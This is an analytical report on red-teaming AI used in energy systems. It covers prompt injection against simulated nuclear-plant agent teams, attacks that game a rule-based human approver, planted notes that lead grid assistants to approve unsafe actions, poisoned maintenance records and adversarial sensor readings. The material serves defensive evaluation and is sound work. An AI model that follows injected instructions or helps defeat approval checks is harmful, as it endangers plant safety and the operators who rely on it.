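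An attacker writing fresh messages can adapt to what the operators do, for example by offering a new reason or asking for something smaller after a refusal. A recording continues as if the original team were still answering, so its fourth message might thank the new team for an approval it never gave. Gradual escalation depends heavily on adapting in this way, and its success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 29.2 per cent in the fresh sessions to 4.9 per cent on replay.

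The lost ability to respond is probably only part of the explanation, because the two sets of sessions also differed. For the replay set, Lee and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three messages from the attacker. A run ends as soon as the plant loses a safety function, so this rule would have removed every attack that succeeded with its first or second message. They also write that almost all successes came within the first three turns, so the rule may have removed many of the most effective attacks. The replay set also contained no sessions from the setting with normal operation and both defences on.

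Replay is still useful because it requires few resources and gives every model identical messages, so it can show whether a software update has reopened an old weakness. Lee and colleagues state that replay does not estimate a model's maximum vulnerability. A utility could replay old attacks after every update and commission fresh ones before approving a new model.

The paper's main text calls the 149 sessions in the replay set the test split, but an appendix lists them as the training split. A developer who trained a defence on the split labelled as training and then repeated the published comparison would be testing the defence on the attacks it was trained on.

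Attackers who adapt can also expose weaknesses in models trained to resist injection. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the success rate of prewritten attacks to nearly zero, but attackers who revised their text after each attempt still succeeded in up to 10 per cent of cases.

### One message, several turns and many attempts

A test that sends one hostile message and checks the response can miss attacks that first build trust or learn how the system reacts. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that let through fewer than 10 per cent of single-message attacks.

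NRT-Bench has a single-message mode, but Lee and colleagues published no results for it, so their study cannot show how much the extra turns helped. If almost all successes came within three turns, the other seven allowed turns made little difference to these attackers.

A ten-turn session is also too short to test a slow attack. At a real utility, someone posing as a contractor could send ordinary requests for weeks before a harmful one, and an assistant that keeps notes from earlier shifts might come to treat that person as trustworthy.

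Making many separate attempts is different from holding one long conversation. VentureBeat reports success rates for repeated attempts from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's safety tests. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

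With an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the attacker would have needed only eight attempts to reach 78.6 per cent. The actual success rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some situations were easy to exploit while nearly every attempt failed in others. A tester should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the share of situations in which at least one attempt worked.

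### What the simulated plant leaves out

The plant is a simplified model described in text. It has 14 continuous variables, such as pressure and temperature, and 11 subsystems, and each alarm threshold depends on one variable. Lee and colleagues say their results concern how a team of agents behaves under attack, not reactor physics. They built four starting conditions but tested only two, leaving out a loss of outside power and a ruptured steam-generator tube.

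The paper also gives no figure for how often the agents lose a safety function when nobody attacks them. This matters most for the 94 of 149 replayed sessions that start with a coolant leak, because the leak worsens even without an attack. But the leak does not seem to explain most of the losses. Gemma 4 lost a safety function in 6 of the 55 sessions that started normally and 12 of the 94 that started with a leak, while Qwen3.5 lost one in 8 of 55 and 9 of 94.

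But the teams may also make serious mistakes in normal operation. Even with the weakest attack strategy, which was mainly aimed at extracting hidden instructions, 9.0 per cent of fresh sessions for GPT-5.4 mini and 10.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with the loss of a safety function. Some of those losses may have had little to do with the attack. Running the same scenarios with harmless messages would provide the missing comparison.

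The simulation also simplifies the human approver by replacing them with a fixed set of rules. This stand-in doesn't get tired or feel rushed, but it can't become suspicious and phone the plant manager to ask whether a message is genuine. In the fresh sessions, attacks designed to game it succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. Those figures partly measure how easy the rules are to satisfy. A real operator responding to AI advice might do better or worse.

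Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who has no physical access, valid operator credentials or direct access to the control console, and who cannot tamper with the simulator or attack the companies that host the models. They also assume that the software that grades and forbids actions works correctly. At a real utility, an intruder with a stolen password might not need to manipulate the models.

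The attacker in NRT-Bench cannot alter the plant's readings either, so the agents can always check a false message against true measurements. An attacker who sent a fake notice of a faulty pressure sensor and also falsified the sensor's readings would remove that check. The studies of false data injection tested manipulated readings without messages, so neither they nor NRT-Bench covers this combined attack.

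### Prompt-injection results from model developers

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their own tests, which cover much newer models. OpenAI distinguishes two types of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that should take priority. An indirect attack hides instructions in material the model reads, like the planted maintenance note in the substation example.

| OpenAI model and date of results | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
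|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | About 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | About 0.01% | 2.87% |

The August figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The October figures follow from the robustness scores of 99.99 and 97.13 per cent that Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If OpenAI used the same indirect tests both times, the attack success rate fell by about a quarter in two months.

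Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. The card also describes the model's overall vulnerability to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. The OpenAI and Anthropic results come from different tests, so they cannot show which company's models are safer.

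Even when the average success rate is low, an attacker who can try repeatedly can have a good chance of succeeding. Suppose someone can file maintenance notes that an assistant reads, and each hostile note has an independent 2.87 per cent chance of working. After 24 different notes, the chance that at least one has worked is about 50 per cent. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could be much lower for a well-protected assistant and higher for one with a weakness that attackers can find.

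None of these percentages predicts what would happen in a control room. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. The environment can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without added safeguards. An assistant that reads outage requests and drafts switching orders would operate in yet another environment.

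OpenAI's figures also can't be compared with the 8.7 to 12.1 per cent in NRT-Bench, because OpenAI counts successful attacks on a model, while NRT-Bench counts sessions in which a team of agents loses a safety function. A model could follow an injected instruction without harming the plant, or reject every injected instruction and still make a bad decision because it relied on a false message.

### Tests on grid assistants

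A few researchers have attacked assistants built for grid work. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), Xia found that, on a simulated local grid, a planted note led two of three recent Claude models to approve one or two of 29 unsafe requests to export more solar power. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) includes 14 adversarial tasks in its benchmark for an assistant that works with a model of the Greek transmission grid.

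*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* is a July 2025 demonstration on a mock-up of industrial control software. The user asked an assistant only for a summary, but hidden text in a document made the assistant issue a command to start a pump.

A version of NRT-Bench for grids or pipelines could keep the operator roles, message routes and graded approvals, and might run on a testbed such as the US Energy Department's Stormbreaker. It would need different timing for each industry, because gas pressures change much more slowly than power flows. A pipeline test that ended with the attacker's tenth message could record a successful defence while the pressure was still falling.

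## Poisoned records and falsified sensors in maintenance prediction

Maintenance planners decide when to open up a compressor or replace a transformer. They work more slowly than control room operators, who act within minutes or hours, and their models use records that can go back years. An attacker therefore has more places to insert false data and more time to do it, but engineers also have more time to notice it.

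### From readings and repair records to a work order

Most large transformers contain oil that insulates and cools them. Overheating and electrical discharges break down the oil and the paper insulation, and each kind of fault releases a different mix of gases, such as hydrogen, methane and acetylene. Utilities have traditionally tested oil samples periodically in a laboratory, but sensors can now measure the gases continuously. *Probabilistic Prognostics and Health Management of Power Transformers* (Kashiwagi, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that forecasts each gas's trend, infers the type of fault from the forecast and estimates the probability of failure within a chosen period. One of its two test cases was a 345-kilovolt transformer with heat damage.

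Other models learn from machines that have already failed. If a compressor broke down on 10 April, the developers label its vibration and temperature readings from 1 March with a remaining useful life of 40 days. The failure date comes from the repair record, and inspection results show which part had worn out. After training on many such histories, the model estimates the remaining life of a machine that is still running.

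A planner or a program then turns the estimate into a work order. A simple rule might be to order a repair when the predicted life falls below 30 days, which leaves time to find parts and a crew.

In this kind of training, one repair record supplies the labels for a machine's whole history. If the company logged readings daily for a year, one false failure date would corrupt 365 labels.

### Three places to plant false data

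Maintenance prediction is open to versions of the three attacks in the substation example, and people often call all of them "poisoning".

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Who could write there | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Past readings, inspection results or failure dates | Technicians and contractors who close work orders, staff who export and clean old data, suppliers who pool customers' records | Find the false records and retrain the model |
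| Falsified sensor readings | Current readings on their way to the model | Anyone who controls a sensor or the network between it and the model | Restore the true readings |
| False text in manuals | Documents that a language-model assistant retrieves | Staff who edit the document library, suppliers who send bulletins | Remove the text and check the work orders it influenced |

Many people handle training data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list historian exports, archived sensor readings, alarm logs, operators' notes and automatic data cleaning among its sources, and point out that errors or manipulation at any stage can contaminate the result. Some of the people in the table's first row would not need access to the model or any live equipment to contaminate the data.

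A false fact in a manual can mislead the assistant even if the text contains no instructions to it. If someone raised the acetylene limit in a transformer procedure, the assistant could quote the false limit exactly as written and advise the planner to wait. A filter that looks only for hidden commands would miss the change.

The same tampering can both poison a model's training data and falsify its input readings. Kashiwagi and colleagues' method needs no labelled failures because it fits its forecast to the transformer's own gas history. An intruder who rewrote that history would change both the data used to fit the forecast and the readings from which it starts.

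### One false record among ten

Suppose a company has records of ten pumps that each failed after 100 hours. A very simple model would predict the average, 100 hours, for the next pump. If someone adds a false record of a pump that lasted 200 hours, the prediction rises to about 109 hours (1,200 hours divided by 11 pumps), though anyone who read the file would notice the 200.

Lifetimes vary with working conditions, which a regression model takes into account. Suppose five lightly loaded pumps lasted 120 hours each and five heavily loaded ones lasted 80. The average is still 100, but the model now predicts 120 hours for a light load and 80 for a heavy one. Adding a false record of a heavily loaded pump that lasted 200 hours raises the heavy-load prediction by a quarter, to 100 hours, and leaves the light-load prediction unchanged. The error affects only the pumps that wear out fastest, so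 an average over all pumps would understate it.

An attacker can also use false records that are harder to spot. A lifetime of 120 hours is ordinary in this file, so a filter that checks only lifetimes would accept a record of a heavily loaded pump lasting that long. One such record raises the prediction for heavily loaded pumps to about 87 hours, and six raise it to about 102.

Many filters for regression models instead remove the records that fit the model worst. With six false records in the file, such a filter can make the model worse. The prediction of 102 hours for heavily loaded pumps is about 22 hours from the true records and 18 from the false ones. A filter that removed the five worst-fitting records would therefore remove every true record for those pumps, and the prediction would rise to 120 hours, although only 38 per cent of the records in the file are false.

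An attacker can poison maintenance records without changing the failure dates. *SAGE* (2026) describes "clean-label" attacks, which alter the other data in a training example but keep its label, so inspections for false labels don't catch them. In maintenance, an attacker could rewrite old vibration readings while the failure date still matches the repair invoice.

### Stealthy poisoning of regression models

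In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks on power-grid models and found that researchers have paid less attention to poisoning than to altered readings. They attribute this gap to an assumption that model training is secure.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested an attacker who wants to remain undetected. In simplified form, this attacker chooses false records that maximise

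α × (model error) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

With α = 1 the attacker cared only about damage, and with α = 0.1 it cared mostly about concealment. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence.

The January 2026 study mentions predictive maintenance as a motivation, but none of its four datasets concerns machinery. They cover interest rates on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances, with between 253 and 9,868 training records each. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear regression on all four datasets and a small neural network on two. The share of false records ranged from zero to 45 per cent.

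Without a defence, the error grew as the attacker gave more weight to damage, though the study shows the sizes of these errors only in graphs. The study also tested three established defences: TRIM, which keeps the records that the model fits best; Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight; and SEVER, which removes records with an unusual influence on training. Some of these helped linear regression against attackers who cared only about damage, but only while the share of false records was below about 15 per cent. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it was without one.

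The settings may explain part of that failure. Some of the defences need an estimate of how many records to reject, and the researchers set it at 40 per cent because they were testing attacks of up to 45 per cent. When only 5 per cent of the records are false, such a defence also discards true records that make up at least 35 per cent of the file. But in a small artificial example, TRIM began to miss false records when they made up about 24 per cent of the data, even though it was given the exact number to remove.

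Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, which rejects records that lie too far from the model's prediction, given how uncertain that prediction is. It doesn't require an estimate of the share of false records, and it outperformed most of the alternatives once that share passed 20 to 30 per cent. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

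Falsifying 15 per cent of sensor readings could mean altering millions of values. The researchers consider large shares realistic because many industrial devices come from the same few suppliers and have the same weaknesses. Reaching 15 per cent of failure records may require only a few false entries. A utility with 34 genuine transformer failures on file would reach that share with six false ones.

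### Attack data in a "normal" archive

Ozbek and colleagues tested corrupted training data on 11 models that detect anomalies rather than predict remaining life. The models learned normal operation from recordings of a water-treatment testbed. The team then added recordings of attacks to the supposedly normal data, as might happen if someone mislabelled an incident or merged the wrong files.

Adding randomly chosen attack data equal to 1 per cent of the archive cut the F1 scores of four of the five detectors that had done best on clean data from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. Four simpler detectors lost no more than 0.07, even when the added data equalled 10 per cent of the archive. A company that chose its detector by its score on clean data could easily have picked one that was vulnerable to this attack.

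The collapse may be smaller in practice. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the recordings at random, so moments just before or after the planted ones could appear in the test data. The same near-copy problem inflated the scores of grid attack detectors, but here it could make the attack look stronger. On the other hand, the team set every alarm threshold with clean, correctly labelled data, which a company with a corrupted archive might not have.

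Adding random noise to the normal readings had little effect. Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level and caution that the result does not cover coordinated or persistent changes, which a deliberate attacker would be more likely to make.

### Altered readings and remaining life

Attacks on current readings have a longer history. In 2020, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* reported on three neural networks that predicted the remaining life of jet engines. Altered readings could raise the networks' typical error by 394 to 451 per cent. But the attacker had to calculate new changes for each set of readings, which requires continuous access to the data and considerable computing power.

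In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (2021), Basak, Rathore and colleagues calculated one pattern of small changes in advance and added it to every set of readings, so they did not have to calculate a new pattern for each set. They aimed to make the equipment's predicted life too long, because they considered a late repair much more dangerous than an early one.

The tests used NASA's simulated engine data and two types of neural network designed for sequences, LSTM and GRU. Each network read 14 sensors over 80 operating cycles. The attacker could change a reading by at most 1 per cent of the sensor's range. An attack counted as successful if the predicted life was more than 10 per cent too long.

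| Network under attack | Network used to calculate the pattern | Predictions more than 10% too long | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No attack | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| LSTM | LSTM | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| LSTM | GRU | 85.1% | 46.7% |
| GRU | No attack | 20.9% | 13.6% |
| GRU | GRU | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| GRU | LSTM | 81.3% | 44.2% |

Without the attack, the LSTM's predictions were already more than 10 per cent too long in 28 per cent of cases, so the attack accounts for about 58 percentage points of the success rate against that model.

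A pattern calculated on one network worked almost as well on the other, so an attacker might not need a copy of the utility's model. However, both networks were trained on the same public dataset. An outsider building a substitute model would first need similar records of the utility's machines, and the study does not show how well the attack works without them.

The pattern would also be hard to apply at a sensor. The network's input at each step is a sequence of 80 cycles, most of them carried over from the previous step, so an earlier reading moves to a new position and generally needs a different change. An attacker could make these changes by controlling the data entering the model, but not by altering each reading once as it left the sensor. Basak and colleagues judged concealment by whether the altered curves looked different from the originals, and did not run the readings through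 a statistical detector.

Later in 2021, Yan, Yang and Qiu of General Electric published a similar test, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the model and access to the communication channel. Changes of up to 2.5 per cent of a sensor's standard deviation raised the mean squared error by 73 per cent. Squaring exaggerates the increase. The root mean squared error rose by about 32 per cent, from 15.6 to 20.5 cycles. Changes of up to 6.5 per cent raised it to 38.8 cycles.

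Yan and colleagues also attacked a fault detector for a chemical plant that includes a compressor. The detector's score for distinguishing faulty from normal operation fell from 0.94 to 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They call both cases real-world applications, but simulators produced both datasets.

Some later work, such as *DODEM* (2023), concentrates on defence. It combines an attack detector with retraining on altered readings, and reports up to 64.6 per cent more robustness than standard training. New attacks have also appeared for other equipment. In *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks*, Min, Joo and colleagues (2026) altered voltage signals from lithium-ion batteries, which are also used in grid storage. Without access to the target model, they changed the slow trends that reveal a battery's age, and they report that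 this misled several models more than existing attacks did.

### Jet engines and grid equipment

NASA's C-MAPSS dataset has become a standard test for remaining-life models because it is free and every training engine runs until it fails. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) and *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026) both still rely on it. NASA has since released a newer version with realistic flight conditions, but Cohen, Huan and Ni note in *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (2023) that this version also uses simulated engines.

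Each row of the original dataset contains an engine number, a cycle number, three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. The dataset has no inspection results, repair notes or manuals to falsify. A researcher could therefore poison the failure times, but could not test whether a false repair record would get past the people and software that handle such records.

The engines also provide far more convenient failure data than grid equipment does. The part of the dataset that Basak and colleagues used has 100 complete histories for training, all with the same type of fault. Kashiwagi and colleagues put the working life of a well-maintained transformer at 25 to 50 years, and owners try to replace transformers before they fail. A model that predicts transformer failures may therefore have few examples to learn from, so each false record would have more influence. An attacker who falsified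 live gas readings might have to keep doing so for months, and a single laboratory oil sample could expose the deception.

The engine data may be more relevant to pipelines, where gas turbines, some derived from jet engines, drive many of the compressors. But a pipeline turbine can run at a steady load for weeks, while an aircraft engine's load changes during each flight.

A few attack studies use other kinds of equipment. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) tested models that judge the condition of bearings, which are used in turbines and compressors, and misled most of them. *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (2023) attacked a model that classifies grid faults. Neither study attacked a model that predicts how long a transformer will last. The published percentages are good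 evidence that small, well-chosen changes can mislead neural networks that read sensor data, but they give little indication of how far a particular utility's predictions would move.

### A late repair and a needless one

If a company follows the 30-day rule for ordering repairs and an attack makes every prediction 48 per cent too long, close to the average error in Basak and colleagues' worst case, the order goes out about 10 days late, when the machine has about 20 days left. The repair is still in time if parts and a crew take two weeks to arrive, but the machine fails first if they take 25 days. A prediction that is 10 per cent too long, enough to count as a success in their study, delays the order by less than three days.

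In November 2026, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar wrote in *ConfGuard* that they knew of no earlier test that followed a falsified sensor reading through an AI agent to the maintenance decision.

Researchers generally agree that a missed repair is worse than a needless one, but the attack studies by Basak and colleagues and Yan and colleagues give no costs for either. The score many researchers report with the NASA data does penalise late repairs more than early ones. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, each prediction adds e^(d/10) − 1 to the score when it is too long and e^(−d/13) − 1 when it is too short. A prediction 20 cycles too long adds 6.4, which is less than twice the 3.7 added by one 20 cycles too short.

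For a large transformer, the difference could be much greater. If an unexpected failure costs $5 million and an unnecessary inspection costs $20,000, an attacker would have to cause 250 unnecessary inspections to do as much financial damage as one failure. But if other checks, such as routine oil tests and protective relays, stop nine out of ten failures, the expected cost of a missed warning falls to $500,000, the cost of 25 inspections.

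Unnecessary maintenance can also do harm beyond its cost. While a crew inspects a healthy transformer, nearby transformers may have to carry its load, and the crew is unavailable to repair one that is failing. False alarms on several transformers during a heatwave could force a utility to choose between disconnecting healthy equipment and ignoring the model.

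## National laboratory testbeds and who else does the testing

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on public datasets or small simulators, and few involved attacking a model that a utility or pipeline company uses. A company that wants its own model attacked needs testers who have suitable equipment and whom it trusts with the model and its data. Three programmes at US national laboratories aim to provide such testers, two at Lawrence Livermore in California and one at Idaho National Laboratory.

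### Three federal programmes

Lawrence Livermore developed its two testbeds with the Energy Department's CESER office. The first, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026. Utilities, suppliers and researchers can upload an AI model that supports grid management, planning or other energy operations and run adversarial tests on it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Stormbreaker followed in July and extends the testbed to language models and AI agents, according to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

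Idaho National Laboratory calls its programme Testing for AI Grid Resilience, or TAIGR. After a workshop in 2025, the laboratory and its industry partners started the AMARANTH project to work on the safety and resilience of grid AI, with funding from the Energy Department's Grid Deployment Office. Huffman describes plans for voluntary tests on the laboratory's full-scale test grid.

| | Mjölnir | Stormbreaker | TAIGR |
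|---|---|---|---|
| What the user submits | An AI model, as an upload | A language model or agent; interested organisations contact CESER | Undecided in August 2025; suppliers and equipment owners would volunteer |
| What the testers vary | The attack | Instructions, prompts, skills, tools, environment and difficulty | Undecided; working groups were to develop the procedures |
| What they measure | Wrong or unsafe behaviour, leaked data, and performance after a failure or compromise | How results change with the setup, and where the system starts to fail | Planned: whether AI-enhanced grid systems stay reliable and predictable |
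| What is public | An announcement | An announcement | Plans and a description of the test grid |

A few web searches found no test results for Mjölnir, Stormbreaker or TAIGR, and no named users or list of attacks for Mjölnir. Press coverage such as FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* doesn't provide any of these. The laboratories may well have tested models privately, since neither Livermore announcement commits anyone to publishing results.

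According to the Mjölnir announcement, comparisons will show which model is most robust "and by what margin", but that margin depends on the attacks used. Uploading a model could give testers access to its internals, which would allow white-box attacks, but the announcement doesn't specify which attacks the platform runs or how much each one may alter the inputs. A model that scores well against random errors could still fail against a learned attacker, as the grid-switching agent did in Tjhay and colleagues' tests.

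### One forecasting model, uploaded and installed

Suppose a vendor sells a model that predicts a utility's next-day electricity demand from the weather forecast, the day of the week and recent demand. The vendor uploads the model to a testbed. The testers raise the forecast temperature for a cold evening by up to two degrees and find that this can lower the model's demand forecast by 300 megawatts. The same attack lowers a rival model's forecast by at most 180 megawatts.

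The testers also try to extract private data. By querying the supplier's model, they can correctly tell in 70 per cent of cases whether a particular factory's consumption records were in the training data, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The supplier can fix this leak before selling the model and can repeat both tests on every new version.

At Santee Cooper, a one-degree change can move demand by about 100 megawatts. On a system like that, an accurate model should lower its forecast by about 200 megawatts when the weather forecast rises by two degrees, so only about 100 megawatts of the 300-megawatt drop reflect a flaw in the model, and the rest comes from the false temperature. A model that ignored the weather would be unaffected by this attack, but its forecasts would be useless, so a robustness score means little without an accuracy score.

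The way utilities install the models can reverse their ranking. Suppose the utility that buys the first model checks its weather feed against a second one and rejects readings that differ by more than half a degree. If the effect shrinks in proportion, an attacker can lower that utility's forecast by only 75 megawatts. A utility that buys the rival model and has no such check is still exposed to an error of 180 megawatts. If each keeps 150 megawatts in reserve, only the second utility runs short, even though its model scored better.

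The installed system can also be weaker than the model alone. For example, the software that feeds the model might reuse yesterday's temperature whenever the weather feed drops out. An attacker could then cause a bad forecast by blocking the feed as a cold spell arrives, without falsifying any data. If the day is four degrees colder than the one before, the forecast comes out about 400 megawatts too low, which is worse than any result of the upload test. The model works correctly on the temperature it receives. The fault is in the fallback rule, which a tester who has only the model's file would never see.

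An upload also captures only one version of the model, which a utility that retrains every month will have replaced within weeks. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* lists model drift and bypassed safety processes as significant risks, and a single upload would show neither.

To test the installed forecaster, a red team would need a copy of the data feeds, the scheduling software and the reserve rules, along with someone who schedules power for a living. The team can't learn from files alone whether that person would question a forecast 300 megawatts below the previous day's when it is just as cold outside.

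### Changing an assistant's setup until it fails

Stormbreaker addresses part of this problem for language models. The Department of Energy names six factors that influence a test's result: the underlying model, its system instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on skills, the available tools and the target environment. Ordinary benchmarks change only the model. The department uses the term "configuration transfer" for changing one or more of the other five under controlled conditions and measuring the effect.

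The NRT-Bench results show why this matters, since the same guardrails helped one model and left another nearly unchanged. But three versions of each of the six components make 729 combinations. At about 72 sessions per combination, as in NRT-Bench, a full test would take more than 52,000 sessions. Changing one component at a time from a fixed starting point needs only 13 combinations, or about 936 sessions.

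Testing each defence separately misses effects that appear only when defences are combined. In NRT-Bench's normal operating condition, the guardrails and the adviser each gave GPT-5.4 mini only modest protection, but together they stopped nearly every attack.

Stormbreaker's other method, limit discovery, makes a scenario harder until the model fails. For an outage assistant, a tester might start with one unconvincing false note among twenty genuine ones, then make the note match the maintenance history, then falsify a sensor reading to agree with it. A utility learns more from the level at which the assistant fails than from an average over easy and hard cases.

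Language models vary from run to run, though, so a single failure doesn't reliably show a model's limit. If an assistant fails 5 per cent of the time however hard the scenario is, testing it once at each of ten levels gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure, which the testers would wrongly report as a breaking point. They need repeated attempts at every level. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts Stormbreaker makes.

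Operators can also use Stormbreaker to test how much a model would help an attacker. A high score on that kind of test is a warning about what intruders could do with the model, while a high score on a defensive task is a reason to consider using it, so anyone quoting a Stormbreaker result will have to say which was measured.

### A full-scale grid and voluntary suppliers

Idaho's test grid operates at up to 138 kilovolts, a common voltage for regional transmission lines, and engineers can use it to test heavy loads and energy storage. It would be most useful for testing AI that operates equipment, such as relays with automated controls or the SPADES controller, which its developers tested only on simulated devices. It would be much less useful for testing the hypothetical demand forecaster, whose errors affect the grid through purchasing and scheduling.

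Real equipment also limits the number of attempts. A simulator can run thousands of attacks overnight, but a test on a transformer takes as long as the transformer takes to heat up, and could destroy it. Testers would probably have to search for attacks in simulation and try only the worst on the test grid. That search could miss an attack that depends on some quirk of the real equipment, so testers would never try it on the grid.

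TAIGR follows the model of CyTRICS, an Energy Department programme that looks for weaknesses in industrial control systems and their supply chains. Huffman reports that many suppliers at the 2025 workshop admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. Alex Jenkins of Aveva, which supplies TC Energy's compressor optimiser, suggested involving suppliers in future research. The organisers were also consulting the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric companies, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards.

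Suppliers know their products best and are unlikely to submit any without some say in how the tests work. But a voluntary programme tends to attract suppliers who expect to do well. If six of ten suppliers take part and five pass, the programme can report a pass rate of 83 per cent. If the other four would all have failed, the rate for the whole market would be 50 per cent. Idaho has promised a transparent methodology, which would let outsiders judge the tests, but it has not said it will name the products that fail.

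NLR offers red-team tests of AI models on its cyber range, which can connect to real devices. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* describes Lantern, a tool that Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses to evaluate adversarial attacks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes evaluation tools and emulated testbeds still in development.

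The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes the laboratories' testbeds as a neutral platform that can hold sensitive data. Neutrality is useful because a supplier may not want a customer to examine its model, and a utility may not want the supplier to have a detailed map of its grid, but both might share them with a laboratory.

### Suppliers, utilities, consultants, academics and AI developers

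Most testers outside the laboratories can examine either the model or the place where it runs, but seldom both.

| Tester | Usual access | Main incentive | Who learns of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the AI | The model and its training data, but only parts of a customer's installation | Fix flaws early without losing sales | Customers, as far as the contract requires |
| Utility's or pipeline company's own team | The installed system, but often not the model's internals | Prevent outages and accidents | Managers, and regulators where rules require it |
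| Consultancy or security company | Whatever the client allows, for a limited time | Win further work and sell its own products | The client, usually in confidence |
| University | Public datasets and simulators | Publish new findings | Anyone, if the work appears |
| AI developer | The underlying language model, but not the control room | Protect and advertise the model | Readers of its safety reports, which rarely concern grids |

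A supplier's team can attack its model thoroughly and still know little about the weather feed at a customer's site. Some suppliers publish such attacks, as General Electric's researchers did for maintenance models, but that work used simulated data and did not test a customer's system. A company's incentives can also change from project to project, as Siemens's did between SPADES and MAGIC.

Utilities' own teams can best see how an AI output turns into an action. They also have good reasons not to publish the weaknesses they find, because publication could help an intruder and the executive who approved the purchase may not want the problem publicized. If thirty utilities run the same model and one finds a serious flaw, the others may never hear of it, even if a regulator has the assessment on file.

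Consultancies and security companies can bring in specialists that a small utility could not employ. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises a platform that combines simulated and real hardware, an OT laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, and security monitoring services. Unit 42's *OT Threat Research* describes a laboratory with real industrial systems at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Both companies benefit when customers worry, and in a 2026 announcement to investors, Booz Allen presented its index of AI hacking ability alongside Guile, its product for countering AI-driven attacks. The index may still be accurate, but readers should check how the test worked before accepting its conclusion.

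University researchers publish more than any other group in the table, and they produced most of the measured results on altered grid readings and maintenance data. Their papers favour attacks that work, because a new way to hide false readings is easier to publish than fifty failed attempts. The literature therefore probably makes successful attacks look more typical than they are.

The prompt-injection tests that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't include a utility's permissions, documents or staff.

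### Two respondents out of 22

The figure that 9 per cent of energy organisations run AI red-teaming exercises is based on only 22 energy and utility respondents. It comes from *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, a brief on the energy sector by Kiteworks, a company that sells software for controlling sensitive data. Electrical Review printed the figure in an opinion piece by a Kiteworks manager, without the sample size.

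The 9 per cent figure represents two of 22 respondents. Every energy percentage in the brief matches a whole number of respondents out of 22, so there is little doubt that 22 is the base. One more "yes" would have raised the figure to 14 per cent. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 29 per cent.

The brief compares the 9 per cent with 24 per cent across all industries and calls the difference the sector's most dangerous vulnerability. The interval for energy includes 24 per cent. If 24 per cent of energy companies did test, a random sample of 22 would still include two or fewer of them about 7 per cent of the time. The gap may be real, but this survey can't establish it.

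The brief also states that 91 per cent of energy organisations have *never* conducted AI red-team exercises. But its table lists AI red teaming as a capability that an organisation has or lacks, and a company without a programme today could still have hired a consultant for one test last year. Neither the brief nor the parent survey, Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), includes the question respondents answered, so a respondent might have counted a few attempts to make an office chatbot reveal customer data. The figure therefore covers any AI at an energy company and does not isolate models that affect breakers or compressors.

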